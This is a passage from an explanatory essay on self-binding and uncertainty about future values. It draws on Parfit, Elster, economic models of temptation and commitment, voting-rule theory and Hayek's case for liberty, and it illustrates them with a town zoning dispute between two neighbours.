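Moral convictions, like the desire to save Venice, usually don't depend on our continuing to hold them. An abolitionist in 1850 opposes slavery because of what it does to the people enslaved. If he comes to favour it at sixty, it will still harm them in the same ways, so his present grounds for opposing it will still apply. The possibility that he will change his mind therefore gives him no reason to keep slavery available, and some reason to rule it out while he still can.

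There are exceptions. A woman who fasts because her religion requires it may think that she would have no duty to fast if she lost her faith. She can leave room for that change without betraying anything she now believes.

Cordasco's two tests do not by themselves exclude slavery. A man who values his family's prosperity and a well-run household could see slave-owning as an expression of both values, and where slavery is legal, he could easily become a slave-owner. People who condemn slavery can still recognise it as a possible future, because recognising a future does not require endorsing it. That leaves the disadvantages of keeping the option open. An abolitionist will give great weight to the suffering of slaves, but only because he already cares about them. The tests would not stop a man who does not care about slaves from leaving room for slavery.

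### Confident people have often been wrong

If people may entrench whatever they feel sure of, they will entrench some terrible laws. A slave-owner in 1850 could have reasoned just as the abolitionist did. He might have been certain that abolition was theft, noticed that his sons were reading abolitionist newspapers, and tried to prevent any later majority from abolishing slavery.

Parfit asked why he should assume that he was more likely to be right now than later, and admitted that he was pulled in both directions. But he noticed that the same doubt applies to other people's views. If humility requires Ana to give equal weight to the views she may hold at sixty-five, she must also give equal weight to the views of anyone else who is as likely to be right, including Ben today. She would then be reasoning from moral uncertainty, and it would no longer matter that the later views will be hers.

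We also rely on present convictions to identify past mistakes. We know that confident people were wrong about slavery only because we are confident that slavery was wrong. If we let past mistakes make us doubt that judgment too, we would no longer have grounds for calling them mistakes. They therefore give us reason to doubt only some of our convictions, especially those that resemble the old mistakes, such as convictions that happen to enrich the people who hold them. Slave-owners had this reason to distrust their views on slavery, while abolitionists with nothing to gain did not.

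A country can forbid slavery and still let anyone argue for it, so even an abolitionist with some doubts can support a ban while the question stays open. If he is wrong, would-be owners lose some income while the argument continues. If he is right and the country keeps slavery legal in the meantime, people spend their lives as property. Few disputes are this lopsided. In Ana's dispute over the zoning code, a mistake in one direction would wrong somebody by delay, and a mistake in the other would destroy something irreplaceable. Her confidence therefore gives her much less justification for locking anything in.

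### The young Russian

Parfit also gives the best-known case of a person guarding against his own later values. A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

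In middle age he does lose his ideals, and asks her to revoke the document. Ordinarily, a person of sound mind can release someone who has made him a promise. Parfit supposes that the husband's judgment is clear, so his wife cannot refuse on the ground that he doesn't know what he is doing. She can think she is still bound only if she made the promise to somebody else, the young man she married, who is no longer there to release her.

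Parfit thinks it natural for the wife to see her middle-aged husband as a different person from the young man who signed the document. But if he is a different person, that undermines the document, because the young man was giving away land that would belong to someone else. Parfit observes that a person who promises on behalf of "all my later selves" invites the reply that he can bind only his present self. The wife cannot consistently treat her husband as a different person when he asks for release and as the same person when the land is given away.

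The case for holding him to the document is stronger if it does not rely on the idea of successive selves. If the peasants have a just claim to the land, they keep it even if he has changed his mind or become a different person, and his wife may refuse to let him revoke the document for their sake. If they have no such claim, and his socialism was only a youthful political preference, it is hard to see why the young man's wishes should override those of the man who has to live with the result.

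### Ulysses and the sirens

Ulysses wanted to hear the sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged to be released. The political theorist Jon Elster made this the standard example of precommitment, which means acting now to prevent oneself from doing something later. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) discusses the traditional view that people precommit when they are calm to prevent decisions they would otherwise make in passion.

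In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In Homer's story they can tell fairly easily, because Ulysses is calm before the song and will be calm again after it, when he will thank them for keeping the ropes tight. The Russian never comes back to his old ideals, so his wife can't expect his thanks.

Even a passing temptation is harder to condemn than it looks. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) describes someone who likes to watch one episode of a television series during a coffee break. Beforehand, she prefers one episode to none, and none to two. After the first episode she wants a second, and later she wishes she had stopped at one. If she foresees this and cannot resist, she can avoid the second episode only by giving up the first.

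It seems obvious that she would do better to watch one episode and stop. But Holton's point about temptation applies here too. If the standard of rationality is her preferences at the time of acting, watching a second episode has become best. According to the paper, calling that a mistake requires a steadier standard that her momentary preferences misrepresent. Ana might have such a standard when a developer makes a dazzling offer for her house, because she can say that the money would distract her from what she cares about. But if she slowly and calmly stops caring about the street, she may have no steadier standard to appeal to. Restricting her later choices would then impose her present values rather than protect her true ones.

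### When an unused option does harm

Temptation can make a shorter menu better even for someone who never gives in. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer modelled this in 2001. In a simple version, *u*(*x*) is how much a person values option *x* on calm reflection, and *v*(*x*) is how strongly it tempts her. The value of a menu *A* is then

max { *u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*) : *x* in *A* } − max { *v*(*x*) : *x* in *A* }

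She picks the option with the highest sum of the two, and loses something if she has had to resist a stronger temptation.

Suppose that Ana, when calm, values keeping her garden at 10 and selling it to a builder at 4. Selling tempts her by 5 and keeping by 0. If the code forbids building on gardens, her menu is worth 10. If the code permits it, she still keeps the garden, because keeping has the higher sum of value and temptation, 10 against 9. But resisting the builder's offers lowers the worth of her menu to 10 − 5 = 5. The option to sell makes her worse off even though she never uses it, which could not happen in Kreps's model.

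### How much freedom to leave a biased chooser

Gul and Pesendorfer's model gives a reason to remove options, while Kreps's gives a reason to add them. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) asked in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* what a person should do if she expects both to learn something about her needs and to face temptation.

In their model, someone divides an amount of money *y* between spending *c* now and savings *k* for later. Before she chooses, she learns how urgent her present needs are. The number θ measures this, and it is higher when spending matters more. If she could decide in advance for each level of need, she would maximise

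θ*U*(*c*) + *W*(*k*)

where *U* and *W* measure what spending and saving are worth to her. When the time comes, she will instead maximise

θ*U*(*c*) + β*W*(*k*)

where β is less than 1, so she gives the future too little weight. The lower β is, the stronger the temptation. She can restrict her later choices beforehand, but nobody else can observe θ, so she can't adopt a rule that lets her spend more only if she really needs to.

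For example, suppose *y* is 100, *U* and *W* are both logarithms, β is 0.8, and θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. In advance, she wants the ratio of spending to saving to equal θ, but if left free, she will choose a ratio of θ/β. The best rule requires her to save at least 44.4 and otherwise lets her choose freely.

| Need (θ) | Spending she would choose in advance | Spending if left free | Spending under the minimum-savings rule |
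|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| 1.25 | 55.6 | 61.0 | 55.6 |
| 1.5 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 55.6 |

The rule restricts her whenever her need, θ, is above 1. It is exactly right for a need of 1.25, the average among those cases. When her need is 1.5, it makes her spend less than she would have approved in advance, and when her need is low, it lets her overspend a little.

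The limit should apply to high spending because if her need is above 1.2, she will want to spend more than 60, which is more than she would have approved for any need. The freedom to spend that much would only help her act on temptation. Smaller amounts could reflect either a real need or weakness, and a rule that prevented spending from weakness would often prevent needed spending too. The minimum savings requirement rises with temptation, from 42.3 when β is 0.9 to 48.3 when β is 0.6. Once β falls to 0.5, the best rule fixes savings at 50, whatever her need.

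Amador and colleagues proved that a plain minimum is the best rule only if higher needs do not become rarer too abruptly. If they do, a person can do better by also forbidding some middle amounts, because more people would drop to the lower amount than jump to the higher one. In a comment on the paper, Ambrus and Egorov (2013) corrected two of its other results. They showed that even with only two possible levels of need, the best rule can involve throwing money away, because the waste discourages a person from claiming a need she doesn't have.

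For Ana, θ stands for changes she would endorse if she could foresee them, and β for an influence she already distrusts. She might expect later residents to have good reasons for more building, some of which she cannot predict, but also expect builders' money to lead them to allow too much. In that case, the model supports wide discretion below a firm upper limit. But it assumes that she knows which way her later judgment will err, and roughly by how much. If she is as likely to become too attached to old roofs as to be too swayed by builders' money, she has no reason to limit only one side.

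Amador and colleagues also apply the same equations to constitutions, where citizens restrict a government rather than themselves. Citizens want a government that can respond to changing needs for public services, but suspect that it will always want to spend more than they would. Under the same condition as before, the best constitution for the citizens caps public spending and lets the government choose any amount up to the cap.

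### Whose hands does a constitution tie?

Elster once saw constitution-making as a political form of self-binding. He changed his mind partly because the historian Jens Arup Seip told him that in politics people "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) calls Seip's claim too stark but closer to the truth than his own earlier view. He adds that Ulysses also constrained his rowers, by putting wax in their ears.

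Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, sets out the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's objections to the comparison with Ulysses. Ulysses is one man who can tell his sober judgment from his bewitched one, whereas a country contains many people who disagree in good faith. When a later majority wants to repeal what an earlier one entrenched, often only the balance of opinion has changed, and there is no reason to treat the earlier majority's judgment as the sober one. Ulysses's sailors also follow an exact order, while judges have to interpret abstract principles and so partly decide for themselves what the constraints are meant to prevent. If the danger is only a passing panic, Waldron thinks a compulsory delay would deal with it. Estlund describes Waldron's central thesis as the claim that reasonable disagreement about justice is so deep that there is no morally available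 basis for letting courts constrain majorities.

Waldron was replying to the political theorist Stephen Holmes, who asked in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988) how government by consent could be compatible with a founding convention that pre-empts later consent. According to Kis, Holmes answered that people cannot decide anything together until they have settled how to decide, so founders who make the procedure hard to change help later generations to act. Waldron accepts that communities need a settled procedure, but denies that choosing one is precommitment, because its purpose is not to exclude any particular decision.

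Kis argues that Waldron's objections would count equally against the elected parliaments Waldron defends, because members of parliament may also disagree with most voters and do not take exact instructions from them. Kis defends constitutional limits on the grounds that some procedures are more likely than others to produce correct decisions. A community can therefore have reason to commit itself to the better procedure even if everyone in it is calm and public-spirited. This is a more promising argument for binding Ben, because he can assess the procedure for himself, but it no longer depends on anyone's fear of her own later values.

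Constitutional limits are also weaker than the ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast, which held however hard he struggled. *Parchment and Politics*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, examines why a popular president would obey a constitutional limit that stands in the way of his immediate interests. Such limits hold only while enough powerful people keep respecting them, so a generation that has wholly abandoned its founders' values may not stay bound for long.

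If Ana distrusts only herself, she can restrict her own choices without restricting Ben's. She can put a covenant on her plot that forbids anyone to build flats there, though it will also bind whoever buys the house. A ban that takes a three-quarters vote to repeal would bind Ben, who has not asked for protection against his later self or hers, and children who cannot yet vote. Ana's fear that she will one day stop loving the old roofs gives Ben no reason to keep them, so she owes him and the children a reason that does not depend on that fear. The abolitionist can give one, because slavery wrongs the people enslaved no matter who comes to favour it.

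## Does uncertainty about future values help people agree?

Cordasco's fourth premise is that other people reason as Ana does, so that doubt about the future leads her and Ben towards rules they can both accept. But doubt could also make them more wary of each other. For example, Ana might refuse a trial she would happily run alone, because Ben will have a vote on whether it ends.

### Choosing a voting rule without knowing one's side

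At least in theory, uncertainty about future preferences leads people to agree on one question: how many members of a committee must approve a proposal before it passes. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, considered a committee choosing this number without knowing what the proposals will be. Each member is equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, whatever the others do, and cares equally about them all. She therefore wants the rule that will most often give her the outcome she votes for.

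Suppose Ana, Ben and a neighbour called Clara form such a committee. Under majority rule, Ana gets her way unless both others vote against her, which happens a quarter of the time, so her chance is 75%. If a change needs all three votes, she always gets her way when she opposes it, but she needs both others when she supports it. Her overall chance is then ½ + ½ × ¼, or 62.5%. It is also 62.5% if any one member can impose a change. The chances are the same for Ben and Clara, so all three would choose majority rule. Taylor (1969), in *Critique and comment*, proved that simple majority is the only rule that does best by Rae's measure.

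Majority rule does best because it gives each vote the greatest chance of deciding the outcome. If everyone is equally likely to vote either way, Ana's chance of getting her way is one half plus half the chance that her vote decides the outcome. On a committee of 101, the other hundred split evenly only about 8% of the time, so majority rule gives her a chance of about 54%, compared with 50% under unanimity. In a town of thousands, the difference would be very small.

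The result also depends on Ana having no idea which side she will be on, but she thinks there is a 0.8 chance that she will oppose flats and a 0.2 chance that she will want them. If the other two are at even odds, majority rule still gives her a 75% chance of getting her way, but requiring unanimity for a change gives her 0.8 + 0.2 × ¼, or 85%. Majority rule gives her the better chance only if her chance of opposing a change is below two-thirds. Strength of feeling, which Rae set aside, matters too. Even if all three are at even odds, Ana does better under unanimity if she minds an unwanted change more than twice as much as missing a change she wanted.

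Most adults keep most of their opinions for decades, so few people can approach a familiar dispute as members of Rae's committee would. People come closer on questions that nobody has thought about yet. For example, Ana and Ben could agree on how the town should decide about delivery drones without being able to agree on a voting rule for flats.

Majority rule has some appeal even when people cannot estimate how likely various future preferences are. In *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025) looked for rules under which at least one voter gets her way more than half the time, whatever the probabilities. Suppose nine residents need six votes to make a change, and five of them want each change that comes up, though not always the same five. Every change fails. If each resident is equally likely to be among the five, she gets her way only four times in nine, and all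 nine would have done better with a rule that always gave the opposite result. Nakada and colleagues prove that the only rules that meet their standard under every possible distribution of preferences are majority rules without ties, in which some votes may count for more than others. The guarantee is modest, because any particular resident may still lose at least half the time.

An agreement on majority rule may not last, either. If each member of a committee of five is equally likely to favor or oppose a proposal, independently of the others, majority rule gives each an 11/16 chance (about 69%) of getting their way. Rae noticed that three of them can raise their chance to 75% by settling each question among themselves and then voting together. The other two then get their way only half the time. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, asks which voting rules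 would survive a vote on whether to replace them. Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson had found that simple majority is the only stable rule among those that treat all voters alike, if people use the same rule for ordinary decisions and for changing the rule itself. Gafni also considers rules that give some people more say than others. When these are included, only a dictatorship is sure to survive, given the same even odds and if indifferent voters may vote either way. People who choose majority rule because they are uncertain about their future values would therefore be wise to prevent an ordinary majority from changing equal voting rights.

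### How a little openness could suit everyone

Choosing a voting rule does not commit anyone to keeping options open. Cordasco's 2026 article has a separate model for that, which extends the reasoning of his two-option model from one person to a whole society. The rules can differ in how many new options they admit, *m*, and in how easily people can reverse a trial, *s*, which runs from 0 to 1. For each resident, a new option has a chance *q* of coming to matter, and is worth *U* if it does. Trying it costs her *k*(*s*), which falls as trials become easier to reverse. She also bears a background cost *C*(*m*), such as evenings spent at hearings, which rises with the number of options. Compared with admitting nothing new, her payoff is

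*V* = *m*[*qU* − *k*(*s*)] − *C*(*m*)

*V* is zero when *m* is zero. As *m* begins to rise, *V* changes at the rate *qU* − *k*(*s*) − *C*′(0), where *C*′(0) is the initial slope of the background cost. Suppose that slope is zero, as it is for *m*². Then anyone for whom *qU* is greater than *k*(*s*) gains from a small enough opening. If this is true of everyone, there is some small *m* that they all prefer to none.

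In this example, *m* = 1 means ten new kinds of building a decade, and the trial cost is 0.2 per unit of *m*. Ana thinks a new kind of building has a 0.2 chance of coming to matter to her and would then be worth 2, so her net gain is 0.2 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.2 per unit. Her background cost is *m*². Ben puts the chance at 0.6, so his net gain is 1 per unit, and his background cost is *m*²/2.

| New kinds of building a decade | *m* | Ana's payoff | Ben's payoff |
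|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 2 | −3.6 | 0 |

Cordasco uses "convergence" to mean only that people find some of the same options acceptable, even if they disagree about which to choose. For example, Ana would most like one new kind of building a decade but would accept two. Ben would most like ten but would accept as few as one. They can therefore agree on one or two, but they will argue over which.

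The agreement depends on trials being easy to reverse. If the trial cost rose to 0.5, Ana's net gain would be −0.1 per unit and she would accept nothing new. The agreement is also fragile, because she can gain at most 0.01. If the town had to hire someone to run the reviews before it could try anything, and her share of the salary exceeded that gain, she would vote against. The formula also treats *U* as independent of *s*, but making trials easier to reverse can leave less worth trying. For example, a builder might not put a lift in a block that has permission for only two years.

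A bigger difficulty is that, in the model, rules are acceptable to a person if they are at least as good for her as admitting nothing new. Admitting nothing is then acceptable to everyone, so some agreement exists before anybody has doubts. But Ben never accepted a ban. His alternative to a deal is to go on fighting, and if he values that at 0.3, he will insist on an *m* of at least 0.37, while Ana will not go above 0.2. Any alternative worth more than 0.18 to Ben prevents a deal, however sincerely both doubt their future values.

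### Options that other people take up

The formula has no separate term for harm from options that other people use. Suppose Clara expects the same net gain as Ana, 0.2 per unit, but also loses 0.5 per unit because her neighbours' new buildings block her light. Her payoff is −0.3*m* − *m*², which is negative for every *m* above zero, so she accepts no new options.

Cordasco could count Clara's loss as part of her background cost. That cost would then no longer start flat, and he lists such cases among the exceptions in which agreement can fail. But such cases are normal in disputes over land. Ana, for example, objected to living next to Ben's apartment, not to his having one.

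At *m* = 0.1, Clara loses 0.04 and Ben gains 0.095, so if they can put these amounts into money, Ben can pay her enough to accept and still come out ahead. They would then agree because of the payment, and Clara's uncertainty about her future values would have played only a small part. Payment is not a serious answer to graver harms such as enslavement, even in a reversible trial.

Even a unanimous vote for a trial may come from overconfidence about what other people think, or will come to think, rather than from doubt. Nakada and colleagues describe voters who are divided over an amendment, with each side convinced that more than two-thirds of the electorate agrees with it. Both sides support a two-thirds rule because each expects to win under it. Economists call this spurious unanimity. Ana might likewise accept a five-year trial of flats because she expects it to put everyone off them,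 while Ben accepts it because he expects it to win everyone over. They cannot both be right, and after five years they will probably resume their disagreement.

### Losing control of a trial

In Cordasco's model, people who try a new option and dislike it lose only what they gave up to try it, as when they order a new dish in a restaurant. But Ana may lose more if she dislikes a new zoning code, because she cannot end the town's trial by herself.

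Strulovici's *Learning While Voting* (2009) studies how this affects people's willingness to experiment. A group votes repeatedly between a safe policy, which gives everyone the same payoff, and a reform that will suit only some members. The members can find out whom it suits only by trying it. In the basic version, anyone who does well from the reform learns for certain that it suits her, while those who have not yet done well from it grow steadily more pessimistic.

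Each member then has two reasons to fear a trial. The group may keep the reform because enough others benefit, even though it does not suit her, which Strulovici calls the loser trap. Or the group may abandon it because too few others benefit, even though it suits her, which he calls winner frustration.

These fears can lead people to reject even a free and instant trial. Suppose the present code is worth 10 to each of Ana, Ben and Clara. A new code would be worth 12 to anyone it suits and 0 to anyone else, and each of them has an independent 50% chance of being suited. If Ana alone could decide whether to keep the new code after the trial, the trial would be worth 1 to her on average, because half the time she would gain 2 and half the time she would return to the old code. If the majority decides, the new code has a 3/8 chance of suiting her and being kept, and a 1/8 chance of being kept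 even though it does not suit her. Her average gain is 2 × 3/8 − 10 × 1/8, or −0.5. She therefore votes against the trial, as do Ben and Clara, who face the same odds.

They would all accept the trial if keeping the new code required all three votes. Nobody could then be trapped, and the trial would be worth 2 × 1/8 = 0.25 to each person. But unanimity makes winner frustration worse, because one person whom the code does not suit can take it away from everyone else. Strulovici shows that for any two fixed voting thresholds, each serves the group better than the other in some circumstances.

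In the basic version, people who share control always experiment less than someone who decides alone, and under majority rule they stop too early for the good of the group. In a very large group, such as a country, members vote as if they could learn nothing useful from the reform, because each will have almost no influence over later decisions. The bias can reverse if people learn from bad news instead. Residents whom the new buildings have not yet harmed may vote to continue even after so many others have been harmed that the town should stop.

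As a remedy, Strulovici proposes that a reform should need more votes to continue the longer it runs, because if it is worth keeping, more and more people should discover that it suits them. In the basic version, a suitable schedule of rising thresholds produces the outcome that is best for the group as a whole. People who start with the same prospects would all agree to the best policy at the outset if they could bind themselves to it, which gives Cordasco's fourth premise some support.

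But the members do have to commit to a threshold in advance. If they can reset it as they go, the result can again fall short, because those still waiting for good news will choose a threshold that suits them and ignore what the others have gained. So the town may need a rigid procedure for changing its code in order to keep the code open to change. This argument also supports the premise only for people with the same prospects, and Ana and Ben already know that flats are more likely to suit him.

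### When the last agreement becomes the default

Many rules remain in force until people agree to replace them. Dziuda and Loeper (2011), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, show that changing preferences can cause conflict under such rules. In their main model, two people repeatedly choose between two policies, and the policy they last agreed on stays in place until both agree to change it.

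Suppose Ana and Ben have this power over the town's building rules. Both might want to allow more flats during a housing shortage and fewer when flats stand empty, but in ordinary years Ben wants more building than Ana. If Ana agrees to relax the rules in a shortage, Ben can veto tightening them once it ends, so she may refuse even though she wants more flats at the time. For the same reason, Ben may refuse to tighten the rules when flats stand empty.

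Dziuda and Loeper work through an example that fits this story. Let ε be the state of the housing market, drawn afresh each period from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Ben's preference for building is 1 + ε and Ana's is 0.01 + ε, and each wants building when their own figure is positive. They want different things only when ε is between −1 and −0.01, which happens 34% of the time. If both care almost as much about the next period as about the present one, Ana votes for building only when her figure is above about 0.8, and Ben votes for it unless his is below about −1.25. Their votes therefore differ when ε is between −2.25 and 0.79, which happens 77% of the time.

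Ana leans against building when she votes, although on average she very slightly favours it, because the default matters to her only in periods when she and Ben disagree, and in those periods she is the one who wants less building. The more stubbornly each of them defends a default, the longer it is likely to last, which makes it more worth defending. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in the published version of *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, add that two people with almost identical preferences can reach complete gridlock if they are patient enough. Prudence makes the conflict worse here because people who care more about the future fight harder over the default.

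In the model, Ana's and Ben's preferences change, but Ben always wants more building than Ana does. If they were as likely to swap sides as to keep them, and would feel equally strongly either way, neither would have a reason to favor one default over the other. Members of Rae's committee agreed for much the same reason. So people find it easier to agree when they don't know which side they will be on. If their values change but they can still predict how they will differ, the changes may only give them more to fight about.

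A default that does not depend on the last agreement removes the distortion, because voting for flats this year no longer weakens Ana's position next year. This is an argument for sunset clauses, under which a rule lapses on a set date. But somebody has to choose what the town returns to then. If it returns to a ban, Ana has won the most valuable point before the bargaining begins. Simple majority rule also removes the distortion, since the voter in the middle can reverse a decision whenever she likes. But under that rule, Strulovici's voters feared being trapped in a reform that suited most of their neighbours.

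### Voting for one's older self

Some changes in preference are fairly predictable. *Voting on majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2004) models projects that cost money now and bring benefits later. Older people are less keen on these projects because they have less time to enjoy the benefits, or because they are richer and pay more of the tax. When people in the model vote on how large a majority future projects should need, they choose more than a simple majority.

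Suppose the town's voters are spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 80, and each project has the support of everyone below a certain age, which varies by project. Under simple majority rule, a project passes if 50-year-olds want it. Someone who is 50 today will be 60 in ten years, and will then want only the projects that 60-year-olds support. Two-thirds of the voters will be younger than she is, so under a two-thirds requirement every vote would go the way she wants at that age. Voters older than 50 today want a requirement at least that high, so a majority supports the two-thirds requirement.

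Polborn's *Endogenous Majority Rules with Changing Preferences* uses a similar model to explain why several American states require a supermajority to raise taxes, and reports some evidence that fits the model. The voters in these models make room for values they do not yet hold, as Cordasco recommends. They do this by making change harder for everyone, including 30-year-olds who would prefer a lower threshold.

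Predictable changes in values also fail to bring people together. Suppose Ana was sure she would want flats at sixty-five, Ben was sure he would want quiet, and each cared only about those later years. Ana would now argue for building and Ben against it, so they would have swapped positions and would still disagree as much as before. To move toward a compromise, they need to be somewhat unsure what they will want later.

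### Groups of three in a laboratory

Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2019), in *Collective Experimentation*, turned Strulovici's problem into a game and tested it on 96 students at George Mason University. The students played 15 rounds in groups of three, with new groups each round. A safe project paid each player 350 tokens, and 20 tokens were worth a dollar. A risky project paid 500 tokens to players it suited and 50 to the rest, and each player had a 50% chance of being suited. If a group began a trial, each player the project suited had a 50% chance of learning this in the first stage and, if they hadn't, another 50% chance in the second. The whole group could see when a player learned this. Half of the students voted before the trial, between the stages and at the end. The other half had no vote between the stages, which in theory is better for the group.

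If one player gets good news in the first stage and the other two do not, those two should, in theory, vote to stop. Each can expect about 346 tokens from continuing, slightly less than the guaranteed 350 from stopping, because the project may pass at the end without suiting her. The player with good news can expect about 396, so the group as a whole would do better to continue.

The students stopped in only 33% of these cases, although theory predicts that they always would. They were apparently much less afraid of losing control than Strulovici's voters. But continuing cost each uncertain player only about 4 tokens, or 20 cents, so she had little reason to think hard about it. When nobody had good news, the students stopped 41% of the time, although theory predicts that they would continue, for an expected gain of about 3 tokens each.

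Taking away the vote between the stages made groups worse off. Groups that voted at every stage earned on average about 3 tokens less than the 1,050 a group would have earned by choosing the safe project every time. Groups without the middle vote earned about 14 less. Freer and colleagues attribute this to overoptimism. At the final vote, about a quarter of the players who had received no good news voted for the risky project anyway. When only one player had good news, groups that reached the final vote adopted the project about 37% of the time, although it was bad for them overall. The middle vote let some groups stop before they could make that mistake. Both kinds of group improved with practice. In the last five rounds, groups with the middle vote earned about 8 tokens more than the safe project would have paid, and those without it earned about 1 token less.

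The experiment supports regular reviews, though not for the reason Cordasco gives. The reviews helped because people vote carelessly or hopefully, and voting again gives them another chance to catch an error. The students were also learning which payoff they had been assigned, over a few minutes and for small sums. They did not come to value anything new or have to live for years with neighbours who had voted the other way.

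### The advantage of seeming certain

In the dispute over the annual number of flats, doubt raised Ana's upper limit from ten to thirty-five and lowered Ben's lower limit from forty to twenty-five. Suppose they now bargain. Ana admits that she may want a flat one day. Ben hides his own doubts and says he will never accept fewer than thirty-five. Ana prefers thirty-five to no deal, so she gives in. If Ben had admitted his doubts and Ana had hidden hers, she could have held out for twenty-five.

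Each of them therefore has a reason to seem more certain than they are. If both exaggerate their certainty, with Ana insisting on no more than ten and Ben on no fewer than forty, they will fail to agree, although any number from twenty-five to thirty-five would suit them both. Doubt about future values can make a deal possible, but each person's doubt is private, and whoever reveals it first weakens their own bargaining position.

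Cordasco recognises that a rigid party can exploit a flexible one. If this leaves the flexible party with most of the burden, she may do better without a deal. He thinks she may also refuse a deal that would benefit her, because accepting it would reward the other side for taking advantage of her openness. She may see the other side's refusal to concede anything as an attempt to dominate her. Ana might then turn down thirty-five flats even though accepting would leave her better off apart from the flats.

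He proposes rules that reduce the advantage of being rigid: the same procedures for both sides, a right for either side to leave, and reviews that bind everyone. In the town, permission for flats and protection of the old streets could both lapse every five years, so Ana would not have a permanent guarantee while Ben had only provisional permission. If neither could block or skip a review, a party who had refused to compromise in the first negotiation would have to defend the result again in five years.

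These rules limit what a stubborn bargainer can win permanently, but they do less to limit what she can win in the first negotiation. A right to leave is also worth most to whoever is happier with what follows. If the ban returns when the agreement ends, Ana can get what she originally wanted by leaving, while Ben gains nothing by leaving. Some people are also not bluffing about how certain they are. The neighbour who has spent thirty years saving old buildings may be one of them, and identical procedures will not make her less certain.

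The rules also do not remove Ana's advantage if she can wait for a deal and Ben cannot. The two will then probably settle near twenty-five flats, the fewest he would accept.

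## What institutions does the argument support, and how have they worked?

Cordasco recommends higher-level rules for handling new options, including freedom of inquiry, open competition, the right to move and protection for many kinds of association. Most liberals would recognise the list. Economists had debated for decades whether doubt about what one will want in the future supports it.

### Hayek on ignorance of future wants

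Hayek argued in the second chapter of *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that the case for freedom rests mainly on ignorance. If people knew everything that affects both their present wishes and their future wants, he wrote, "there would be little case for liberty". Because they don't, and because nobody can tell in advance whose ideas will turn out best, he wanted many people to be free to try things. Their efforts, he argued, bring about "what we shall want when we see it". He thought this was true of ends as well as means, because nobody knows what the next generation will find good or beautiful. The Foundation for Economic Education also published part of the chapter as an article, *The Case for Freedom* (1960).

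So far, Ana has valued openness for options she might use herself. Hayek thought that people benefit mostly from freedoms they never use, and that a freedom only one person in a million uses may matter more than one everybody uses. Suppose a builder works out how to fit a lift and six flats inside the shell of an old house. Ana would never have built anything herself, but at sixty-five she could live in one of those flats without losing the old roofline.

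Hayek claimed that society gains on balance, but he admitted that the process brings misfortune to people who deserve it no more than those who prosper. A social contract argument has to give Ana a reason of her own, and she can't be sure of ending up among the winners. The gap between a gain for society and a reason for each person is especially wide in disputes over land, because neighbours have to live beside whatever an owner tries. In a later chapter on housing, Hayek accepted that property rights alone do not settle how people should build in a crowded city.

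A blogger at Econlib (2017) thought Hayek had overstated his case. The blogger argued that even if everyone knew all their future wants, people would still need freedom, because a government that knew what they wanted might not give it to them. This is a good reason for liberty that doesn't depend on changing values. Unlike Cordasco's argument, it would persuade someone who is certain that her values will never change.

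Doubt about future values supports some liberal institutions better than others. The freedoms to read, speak, move and change jobs are useful in almost any future and usually place little burden on other people. The case for Hayek's limited government is weaker. Betty, who might one day want to retrain as a doctor, could prefer higher taxes and a publicly funded course to lower taxes and fees she can't afford. But she might also come to care more about keeping what she earns, so she can't work out how high taxes should be just from knowing that her values may change.

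### Liberty to become someone else

Buchanan went further than Hayek in his 1978 essay "Natural and Artifactual Man". He denied that people have well-defined objectives before they choose. In his view, someone who pays for an education is investing in becoming a different person with different preferences. Cafe Hayek's *Buchanan on Becoming* (2011), a blog post of extracts, includes his line "Man wants liberty to become the man he wants to become." Buchanan added that man wants this liberty because he does not know which man he will become.

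Rizzo (2013), in *James M. Buchanan*, argues that choosing takes time, and that people gain experience and form their preferences as they choose. The case for free choice therefore can't rest only on satisfying preferences people already have.

If Buchanan is right, Ana's estimate that a ban could leave her 50 worse off is less reliable than it looked. She had treated the strength of her later wish for flats as a fact she would eventually discover, but on his view her own choices will help determine it. This also gives her a reason to want room to make those choices.

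Sugden, whom Buchanan deeply influenced, thinks this is the wrong way to defend liberty to every citizen. In *What should economists do now?*, he points out that a person who finds her own choices predictable would have no reason to value liberty if its value lay in unpredictability, and a person with no wish to remake herself would have no reason to value it if that were its purpose. Sugden had chosen coffee over Coke hundreds of times in five years and could not remember ever choosing Coke. He still wanted Coke to remain available because he could imagine wanting it, and he didn't think he owed anyone a further explanation.

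Sugden's approach could appeal more than Cordasco's to people who expect to change very little. Leaving Coke on the menu takes almost nothing from anyone, but other options conflict. If Ana says she might want the old street and Ben says he might want a flat there, both have a claim of Sugden's kind, so his approach doesn't settle their dispute.

### Does it matter which preferences one acquires?

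Sugden judges institutions by whether people have the opportunity to satisfy whatever preferences they come to have. He imagines a "responsible agent" who regards her later preferences as her own, even if they are not the ones she would now like to have. The economist Christian Schubert objects that people also care which preferences they acquire, and sometimes restrict their future options for that reason. He would judge institutions by whether they let people try out and learn new preferences.

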